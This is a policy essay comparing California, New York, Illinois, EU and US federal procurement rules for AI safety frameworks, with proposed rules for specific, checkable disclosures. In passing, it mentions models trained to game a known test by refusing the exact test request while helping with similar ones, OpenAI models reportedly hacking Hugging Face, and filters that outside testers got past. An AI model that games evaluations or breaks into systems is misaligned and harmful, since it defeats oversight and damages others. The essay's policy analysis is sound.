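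A company that signs the Code must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework and notify the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Some of the requirements for the framework's contents are as loose as California's. For example, it needs only a "high-level description" of the company's processes and of the safeguards for each tier of risk. Other requirements are more demanding. The company must both describe and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the tiers, and the points in a model's life at which it will run extra tests.

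The Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. None of the three state laws requires anything similar. If a developer writes that it sees a 70% chance of reaching its next biological risk tier by June 2027, readers learn how close the developer thinks it is to that tier, and after that date they can begin to judge its forecasts.

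One missed forecast would prove little, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. But a developer that gave 70% to each of ten events and saw only two happen would need to explain why. The Code also allows a range of dates, and one as wide as "between six months and five years from now" would be almost useless. A forecast also can't be checked unless people can tell whether a model has reached the tier it refers to.

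The rule that a framework must be state-of-the-art, unlike a list of required topics, forces a developer to keep updating its text, because the standard rises when a competitor does better. But the developer's lawyer will probably compare the draft with other developers' frameworks to show that it is no worse, which encourages shared wording.

Under the Code, officials can also question companies about what they write. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, seeking access to models or recalling them. An official who reads "at appropriate points" can ask which points, as SEC staff do in comment letters. EU confidentiality rules cover what companies send to the AI Office, so developers have less reason to be guarded with officials than with the public. Their answers may improve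 supervision without reaching other readers. The Code's drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough staff for this work and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | A description of how the developer "approaches" ten topics | A description "in detail" of how it "handles" the same ten | As in California | High-level descriptions, plus justified risk criteria and forecasts |
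| When the framework changes | Publication with a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | As in California | As in California | A changelog for every update, with reasons |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Supervision by the AI Office |
| Consequence of a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enforcement under the AI Act |

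### What federal contracts ask for

The US government also asks AI vendors for documents when it buys their models, but under its main instruction to agencies, those documents need not include a safety framework. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the White House budget office (OMB), implements President Trump's order that the government's language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. National security systems are exempt.

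Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a card summarising the model, system or data, resources for using the product, and a way for users to complain about biased or untruthful answers. A general email inbox satisfies the last requirement. Established developers already have most of this, so they can comply by sending existing documents.

An agency can also ask for optional items, which are much more specific. They include the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, benchmark scores, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything, and the country where any foreign training took place. Another item covers changes the vendor made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, which, read literally, includes California's.

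OMB tells agencies to make these requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a failure. Before signing, an agency can also reject a vague answer and ask again, as the investors in Climate Action 100+ could. This gives agencies more leverage than readers of a public framework, but they must know what to ask. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

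The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has also proposed a contract clause. The March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have gone into every contract for AI capabilities. Contractors objected, and GSA published a narrower version in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the new clause applies only where a language model processes government data, but it gives the contractors it covers more detailed duties. Its documentation duties have limits, including an exception for trade secrets (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The clause was still a proposal as of 20 July (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

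GSA's clause mainly concerns what happens to the government's data. A vendor could meet both sets of federal terms without disclosing when it would consider a model too dangerous to release. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, although a request for a model card is unlikely to cause such a conflict.

### Model text and successive versions

A company drafting its first framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written as if by an imaginary developer. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The example draws mainly on the EU Code, but also on California's law and METR's study of what existing frameworks have in common. An August 2025 version, which METR released into the public domain, combines sample wording with placeholders for the developer to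 fill in.

METR's example could help by leading developers to put comparable information in the same order, much as Lang and Stice-Lawrence found that shared terms helped investors. It could also supply sentences that are true of nearly every developer, as Mayer Brown's model Item 1C may do for companies' cybersecurity disclosures. The placeholders will matter most, because a developer that fills one with its own test and cut-off score has written something informative, even if the structure is borrowed. METR cautions that the document doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, but a busy drafter may treat it as one.

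Because a vague framework and a precise one can both comply, the legal texts can't show whether frameworks have drifted toward boilerplate. That takes a comparison of each developer's successive versions, and the similarity scores that researchers use on annual reports would be a poor guide. Suppose a framework contains this sentence:

> Outside testers must confirm that our safeguards work before we release any model that crosses this threshold.

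If the next version replaced "must" with "should", the old and new sentences would have a cosine similarity of 18 ÷ 19, or 0.95, but the developer could release the model without the testers' confirmation and still claim to have followed its framework. Both sentences would score zero for specificity.

A framework can also become weaker without becoming vaguer. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework dropped a pledge to pause. Removing a pledge reduces what a developer has promised, but whether readers learn less depends on what replaces it. "We will keep training even if our safeguards are not ready, as long as a competitor is close behind" would be alarming but very informative, while "We will consider all appropriate options" would be drift toward boilerplate. Anyone grading successive versions has to score the strength of a commitment separately from its clarity to distinguish commitments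 that were openly weakened from those that were weakened through evasive wording.

The disclosure laws allow such retreats. A developer in any of the three states can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. No standard governs how good the justification must be, so "to reflect our evolving understanding of risk" might pass. The developer is also the first to judge whether a change is material, and it might well decide that replacing "must" with "should" is not material.

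The 30-day deadline for publishing changes is another weak point. Suppose a developer loosens a threshold on 1 March, releases a model under the looser threshold on 10 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The developer has met the deadline, but for nearly three weeks people used the model while the public framework still contained the old threshold. An attorney general could argue that the published version was binding until the developer replaced it, but the state laws don't settle the point.

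The EU Code is stricter about recording changes. It requires every update to have a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, even if the company considers the change unimportant. A similar list would help investors notice edits in annual reports. The changelog would have to include the change from "must" to "should".

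## Design rules for AI safety framework requirements

A government that requires AI safety frameworks could borrow seven design features from other kinds of disclosure.

| Design feature | Where it was tried | Result | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | New Zealand climate reports | Companies covered 64% of the listed points, up from 38% | Good on coverage, weak on quality |
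| Fixed fields and numbers | US mine safety tables | Injuries fell 13% relative to mines outside the rule | Fairly good, though the reason is unclear |
| List of changes with reasons | Risk-factor updates in US quarterly reports | Companies added Covid-19 quickly, mostly in generic words | Weak, because the rule asks for much less than a full list |
| Event-triggered reports | Form 8-K on cyberattacks | AT&T reported what intruders took and when, but many early reports covered minor incidents | Moderate, mostly from one year of filings |
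| Review before acceptance | SEC comment letters | After a letter to the industry leader, other companies wrote more specific text | Moderate, but the review came after publication |
| Penalties | US securities lawsuits | Judges rejected vague warnings less often than specific ones | Moderate, from 144 lawsuits |
| A reader who must decide | Los Angeles restaurant grades | An A brought in 5% more revenue than a B | Good on diners' choices, weak on hygiene |

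Penalties are the awkward case, because enforcement seems to have rewarded vague text.

### What a framework should have to contain

For each capability threshold, a rule could require the developer to state:

- the name and version of the evaluation it uses
- the result that would put a model over the threshold
- the latest model's result, with the date and the name of the tester
- the safeguard that follows if a model crosses the threshold
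- any condition that would release the developer from its promise

The last item is there because some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains.

Developers could commit to much more in their frameworks than they do now. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. A framework combining the best published provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so a government could in principle triple the typical score by requiring only what some developer has already promised. But the scores measure only promises, and a company far behind the leaders can promise a lot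 without expecting to have to deliver it.

Most of these items would work best as fixed fields, with "not tested" as a permitted answer, so that developers who have run no test have to say so. Developers can also put numbers on some promises. The South Korean company Naver, for example, promises new evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but seven of the 12 developers scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing.

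When a developer revises its framework, it should have to list every change to a commitment, say whether each change strengthens or weakens the commitment, and publish a marked-up copy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven developers. For eight of the pairs, the developer had published some account of its changes. For 64% of 392 material changes, those accounts did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the account did mention the general class of commitment, and counting these as disclosed lowers the figure to 30%.

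The accounts also left out weakened commitments more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%). Google DeepMind, for example, once set a threshold for AI research at a substantial speed-up over the pace of 2020–2024, and gave a doubling as an example. The revised threshold drops the example and compares progress only with "historical rates", yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

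Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person independently coded the changes. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that readers can't depend on a developer's own summary. A marked-up copy is more complete. In the one revision with a marked-up copy that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five material changes, while the prose summaries missed two.

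Between revisions of its framework, a developer should have to report within a few days if a model crosses a threshold, a promised test doesn't take place, a safeguard fails in use, or a model is stolen. The developer wouldn't first have to decide whether the event was "material", and that decision is the weak point of Form 8-K.

Federal contracts already use short deadlines of this kind. GSA's revised AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contractors have 72 hours after discovery to report a material violation of the clause or a security incident that may affect government data. For security incidents, they must then send daily updates. Europe's rules are broader than the American state laws on thefts. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission's non-binding guidelines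 count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model as serious incidents.

Some of this information could help an attacker, so developers need a confidential annex for it. The annex could hold the test questions, the methods that got past a safeguard and the details of how the developer stores its models. The public part would list what the annex contains and give the result. A developer might publish "Outside testers found two ways past our filters, and we have closed both," and describe the two methods in the annex. Officials could check the public statement against the annex. Names of committees, dates of tests and pass marks would rarely belong in the annex.

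Finally, an official should have to read the framework before accepting it, and then use it in a decision. A contracting officer could send questions, wait for the answers and record which entries led her to approve the purchase. If she can't name any, either the framework has no useful content or the form requires the wrong information.

### A provision on biological weapons, rewritten

Suppose an AI developer offers its newest model to a government agency and sends a framework with this invented provision:

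> We take the risk of biological misuse seriously. We regularly evaluate our models for relevant capabilities, working with external experts where appropriate. If a model approaches a level of concern, we will consider additional safeguards proportionate to the risk before deployment, and we will update our approach as the science evolves.

The passage has 50 words and no named entities, so its specificity is zero. The agency sends it back with the list of required items, and the developer replies:

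> A model crosses threshold B1 if biology students who use it complete the Wren planning task at least twice as often as students with a search engine. Calder Labs tested Model 4 in May 2026. Nine of 30 students succeeded with the model and six of 30 with a search engine, a ratio of 1.5, so Model 4 is below B1. We will not release a model that crosses B1 until Calder Labs has spent 200 hours trying and failing to bypass the model's safeguards. We repeat the test every six months. Annex B, for officials only, contains the task and full results.

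This version has 100 words and, by the categories Hope and colleagues used for risk factors, five specific details: two mentions of Calder Labs, May 2026, 200 hours and six months. Its specificity is 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05, about average for a risk-factor section. The formula leaves out the test results because they are plain counts rather than dates, percentages or sums of money. Including plain numbers and the names of the test, model, threshold and annex would raise the score to about 0.15. An agency that screened frameworks with the standard formula might reject a good provision, so agencies should judge provisions by the questions they answer.

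| Buyer's question | Generic provision | Rewritten provision |
|---|---|---|
| What result would hold up a release? | "A level of concern" | Success at least twice as often with the model |
| Has this model reached it? | No answer | No, the ratio was 1.5 |
| Who ran the test, and when? | "External experts where appropriate" | Calder Labs, in May 2026 |
| What happens if a model crosses the threshold? | The developer will "consider" safeguards | No release until testers fail for 200 hours |
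| When is the next test due? | No answer | By November 2026 |
| Was the test large enough? | No answer | No |

The developer didn't give the last answer, but the agency can calculate it from the figures. With 30 students in each group, chance has a large effect on the ratio. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 3.7, so the model might not help, or it might more than triple the students' success rate. At these success rates, Calder Labs would need nearly 300 students in each group to rule out a doubling. The agency could ask for a bigger trial, or ask the developer to apply the safeguard until it has one.

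The rewritten provision could also be precise about the wrong thing. The Wren task might be so hard that few students could do it even with help, or so unlike real laboratory work that the result means little. An expert with access to the annex could check for these flaws, which would be impossible with the generic version because it didn't mention a task.

### Why enforceable promises become vaguer

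The developer has now made a promise it could break, and its lawyer will notice that this exposes the company to a penalty under the state laws.

Suppose the developer releases five models a year that cross the threshold, and each time there is a 10% chance that commercial pressure will cut the outside testing short of 200 hours. A breach would cost the developer a $1 million fine and, say, $10 million in lost business and bad publicity. The expected cost of the promise is 5 × 0.1 × $11 million, or $5.5 million a year. If the developer promised only "appropriate outside testing", nobody could easily prove a breach, and the expected cost would be close to zero. The specific promise might please some customers, but unless that is worth more than $5.5 million a year, the lawyer will recommend the vague wording at the next revision.

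Larger fines make this worse if nothing else changes, because they give every developer a stronger reason to make fewer promises. An earlier version of California's bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. With that fine, the same promise would cost the developer an expected $10 million a year.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute under that law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the safeguards were necessary only when that risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It denied any violation but called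 its framework's wording "ambiguous". An official at the legal advocacy group Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The ambiguity gave OpenAI an argument that it would not have had under a definite rule, though it also brought the company bad publicity.

It isn't yet clear whether penalties lead developers to weaken their frameworks. Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. But developers were doing this before any of the promises were enforceable. Among revisions for which the developer published some account, weakening made up 78% of the changes before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. This comparison covers only three pairs of versions before that date and five after it, so it could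 miss a modest effect in either direction. Stelling and colleagues give an example from 2025, when xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Competition and second thoughts can explain changes like these without legal pressure. Evidence from securities law makes it plausible that penalties will weaken frameworks, but this is still a prediction.

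A developer can also leave its precise promise in place but avoid admitting that a model has triggered it. The first versions of Anthropic's framework required expensive safeguards, or even a pause, when a model reached higher capability levels. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company came to see this as an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). This is the best reason for making developers name the test and the pass mark in advance. If the Wren result then comes out at 2.3, it will be much harder for the developer to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

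A disclosure can promise less without being worse. Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, but concluded on balance that candour about the company's constraints was better than a commitment it wouldn't keep. The new version of its framework defines the threshold for automated research fairly clearly, as a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. But the company no longer promises to make a full case that the risks are acceptable before going beyond its earlier, lower threshold. A regulator who only wants informative text should accept this trade, but one who wants safer models has to regulate the safeguards themselves, because a disclosure rule can't stop a company from openly promising very little.

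### Ways to make precision pay

The agency could set minimum content and reject any framework that lacks it. A developer that wants the contract could then no longer use the lawyer's vague wording. This is the most effective remedy because it works even if the developer sees no advantage in precision. But the developer still chooses the numbers, so if it fears the consequences of breaking a promise of 200 hours, it can promise 20. The agency therefore needs someone who knows that 20 hours is too few, and it needs to set minimums for the most important numbers.

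Contracts could also make the boilerplate problem worse. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, on the March 2026 draft, warns that making AI requirements material to payment could expose contractors to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages. If every ambitious target in a framework carried that risk, few lawyers would approve one. It would be safer to attach the heaviest liability to facts the developer already knows, such as whether the Wren trial took place and how many students succeeded. Missing a target for future testing should carry less liability.

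A government could instead reward precision, most obviously by waiving the fine when a developer misses a precise target and reports it promptly. In the example above, though, that would lower the expected cost only from $5.5 million to $5 million, because most of the damage comes from lost business and bad publicity. Extra sales would be a stronger incentive. Suppose a precise framework raised the developer's chance of winning a government contract by five percentage points, and the contract would earn it $100 million. The higher chance would be worth $5 million. With another $1 million from private customers who value precision, the total gain would slightly exceed the expected cost.

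The credit has to depend on something an official can check. Congress offered companies legal protection for "meaningful" warnings in 1995, and some judges accepted boilerplate. An agency that gave credit for every number would get frameworks full of numbers, including irrelevant ones, so it should give credit only for the required items.

Penalties for empty answers make vagueness expensive. If the developer's framework had five empty fields and each cost it $1 million a year, precision would need to bring in only a little over $500,000 a year to be worthwhile, because the vague version would cost $5 million. Officials would need a workable definition of "empty". They could ask whether any test result or event would show the answer to be wrong, and whether any other developer could give the same answer regardless of what it did. "We consider additional safeguards" fails on both counts. "We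 have not tested this model for biological risks" passes, even though it may be alarming.

No regime in this comparison has fined companies just for uninformative disclosures, and even the SEC's case against Check Point depended on an intrusion. A court might find such a fine too subjective, so an official should first explain what is missing and give the developer, say, 30 days to supply it. The fine also has to exceed whatever the developer saves by withholding the information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that developers may rationally ignore rules on disclosing their training data if an honest answer would expose them to more serious claims under copyright or privacy law.

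Requiring minimum content seems to be the best starting point where a buyer can reject a framework, with credit for developers that go beyond the minimum. Fines for empty answers are more useful for frameworks that developers publish under state law, because nobody can reject those frameworks. All of these measures require an official who can recognise a bad answer.

### Old tests, box-ticking and small developers

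Any test that a legislature writes into law this year could be useless within two years. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state's law for requiring disclosure instead of "rigid technical requirements" while the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour. Fixed numbers can also miss risky models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's computing threshold, although a US government centre had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models.

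But a rule can set the questions and let the developer choose the tests. The law would require a named test with a pass mark, and the framework would name the Wren task until a better test was available. Each test could expire, perhaps a year after the developer adopts it. A developer that replaced a test would run the old and new versions on the same model once, so readers could see whether the new one was easier. Where no good test exists, the developer should say so in that field. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own and relies on proxies. That is useful to know, and "proxy only" could be one of the permitted answers.

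Box-ticking is a more serious objection, as New Zealand companies' near-perfect scores on climate governance suggest. A framework template should therefore be short and leave out questions that every developer can answer well without doing anything, such as "Does senior management oversee safety?" A better question is "How many releases did senior management delay last year, and why?", because a developer that delayed none would have to say so.

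A developer may also train its model to do well on a known test, or to refuse the exact request in the Wren task while helping with similar ones. Keeping the task in the confidential annex helps a little, but the developer has read the annex. The outside tester could hold back some tasks until the day of the trial.

The costs weigh most on small companies. If a trial costs $500 per student and needs 600 students for a reliable result, the total is $300,000. That might put a start-up with ten staff out of business, but it would be negligible for a company with $20 billion in revenue. When OpenAI called in August 2026 for California's law to go further, one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect the company's lead by hindering its competitors.

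State framework rules mostly avoid this problem because they apply only to very large developers. Federal purchasing rules reach much smaller companies. Mondaq describes a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool built on another company's model. Under the March draft, the firm would have had to vouch for a developer whose standard terms it couldn't negotiate. The clause now in force passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. For safety frameworks, the simplest answer is for the model's developer to file once and every reseller to cite that filing. Small companies that build their own models could be exempt from expensive trials until their models are nearly as capable as the leading ones.

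Writing precisely requires comparatively few resources. On 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, the best score came from a company outside the five they considered the leading developers. Fair fines are harder to set. LawAI discusses a critic's argument that the penalties in an early version of New York's law might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones. Setting fines as a share of revenue would mostly solve this problem.

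### How frameworks differ from company reports

Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies fall under California's framework requirement, whereas thousands file risk factors with the SEC. If an official spent 100 hours on each framework, she could review all of them in less than half a year. Brown and colleagues found that companies learned from SEC letters to their competitors, but she wouldn't have to rely on that. The small number also creates a risk. If she accepts an empty answer from one developer, the others will soon know, and she may have no better example left to compare it with.

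Readers of safety frameworks are also more expert than most people who receive mandated disclosures. Investors apparently took months to notice important changes in annual reports, but the Midas Project compared OpenAI's release with its framework within about a week. So it may be worth requiring technical detail that wouldn't help a shopper. Expert readers still need some way to act on what they find, and a watchdog group can only complain.

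Evidence from mines and restaurants, which are inspected often, is of limited help with catastrophic risks. Nobody can check a framework's provision on biological weapons against a record of past attacks by people using AI models. The only regular evidence is from tests, which measure what students do in a trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of these frameworks uncertain and notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance. Smaller failures can provide some of the missing evidence. OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which gave readers a real event to compare with the company's promises about control. Such comparisons are another reason to require reports of failed safeguards even when nobody was hurt.

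The largest difference is that a government agency can decline to buy a model whose developer won't name a test. The SEC can ask the drinks company to describe its dependence on Harlow Glass, but it can't forbid the company to have only one supplier. FedScoop reports that the clause now in force also lets the government run its own automated assessments of a model, including for safety, and suspend the model's use at any time.

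That power is limited when there are few sellers. If all of them give vague answers, the agency must accept a vague answer or go without a model. An agency that has already built its work around a model will also find it hard to switch. The agency's interests may also differ from the public's. For example, an agency that uses a model to summarise tax letters has little direct reason to care whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

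A government buyer may even press vendors to loosen their safety restrictions. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon demanded terms allowing "any lawful use" without safety restrictions, and that when a vendor refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk. The March draft of GSA's clause would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of a vendor's own discretionary policies. A developer that had promised in its framework to block certain requests could then have had to break that promise or give up the contract. Before agencies use purchasing to enforce safety commitments, their standard terms have to allow vendors to keep those commitments.
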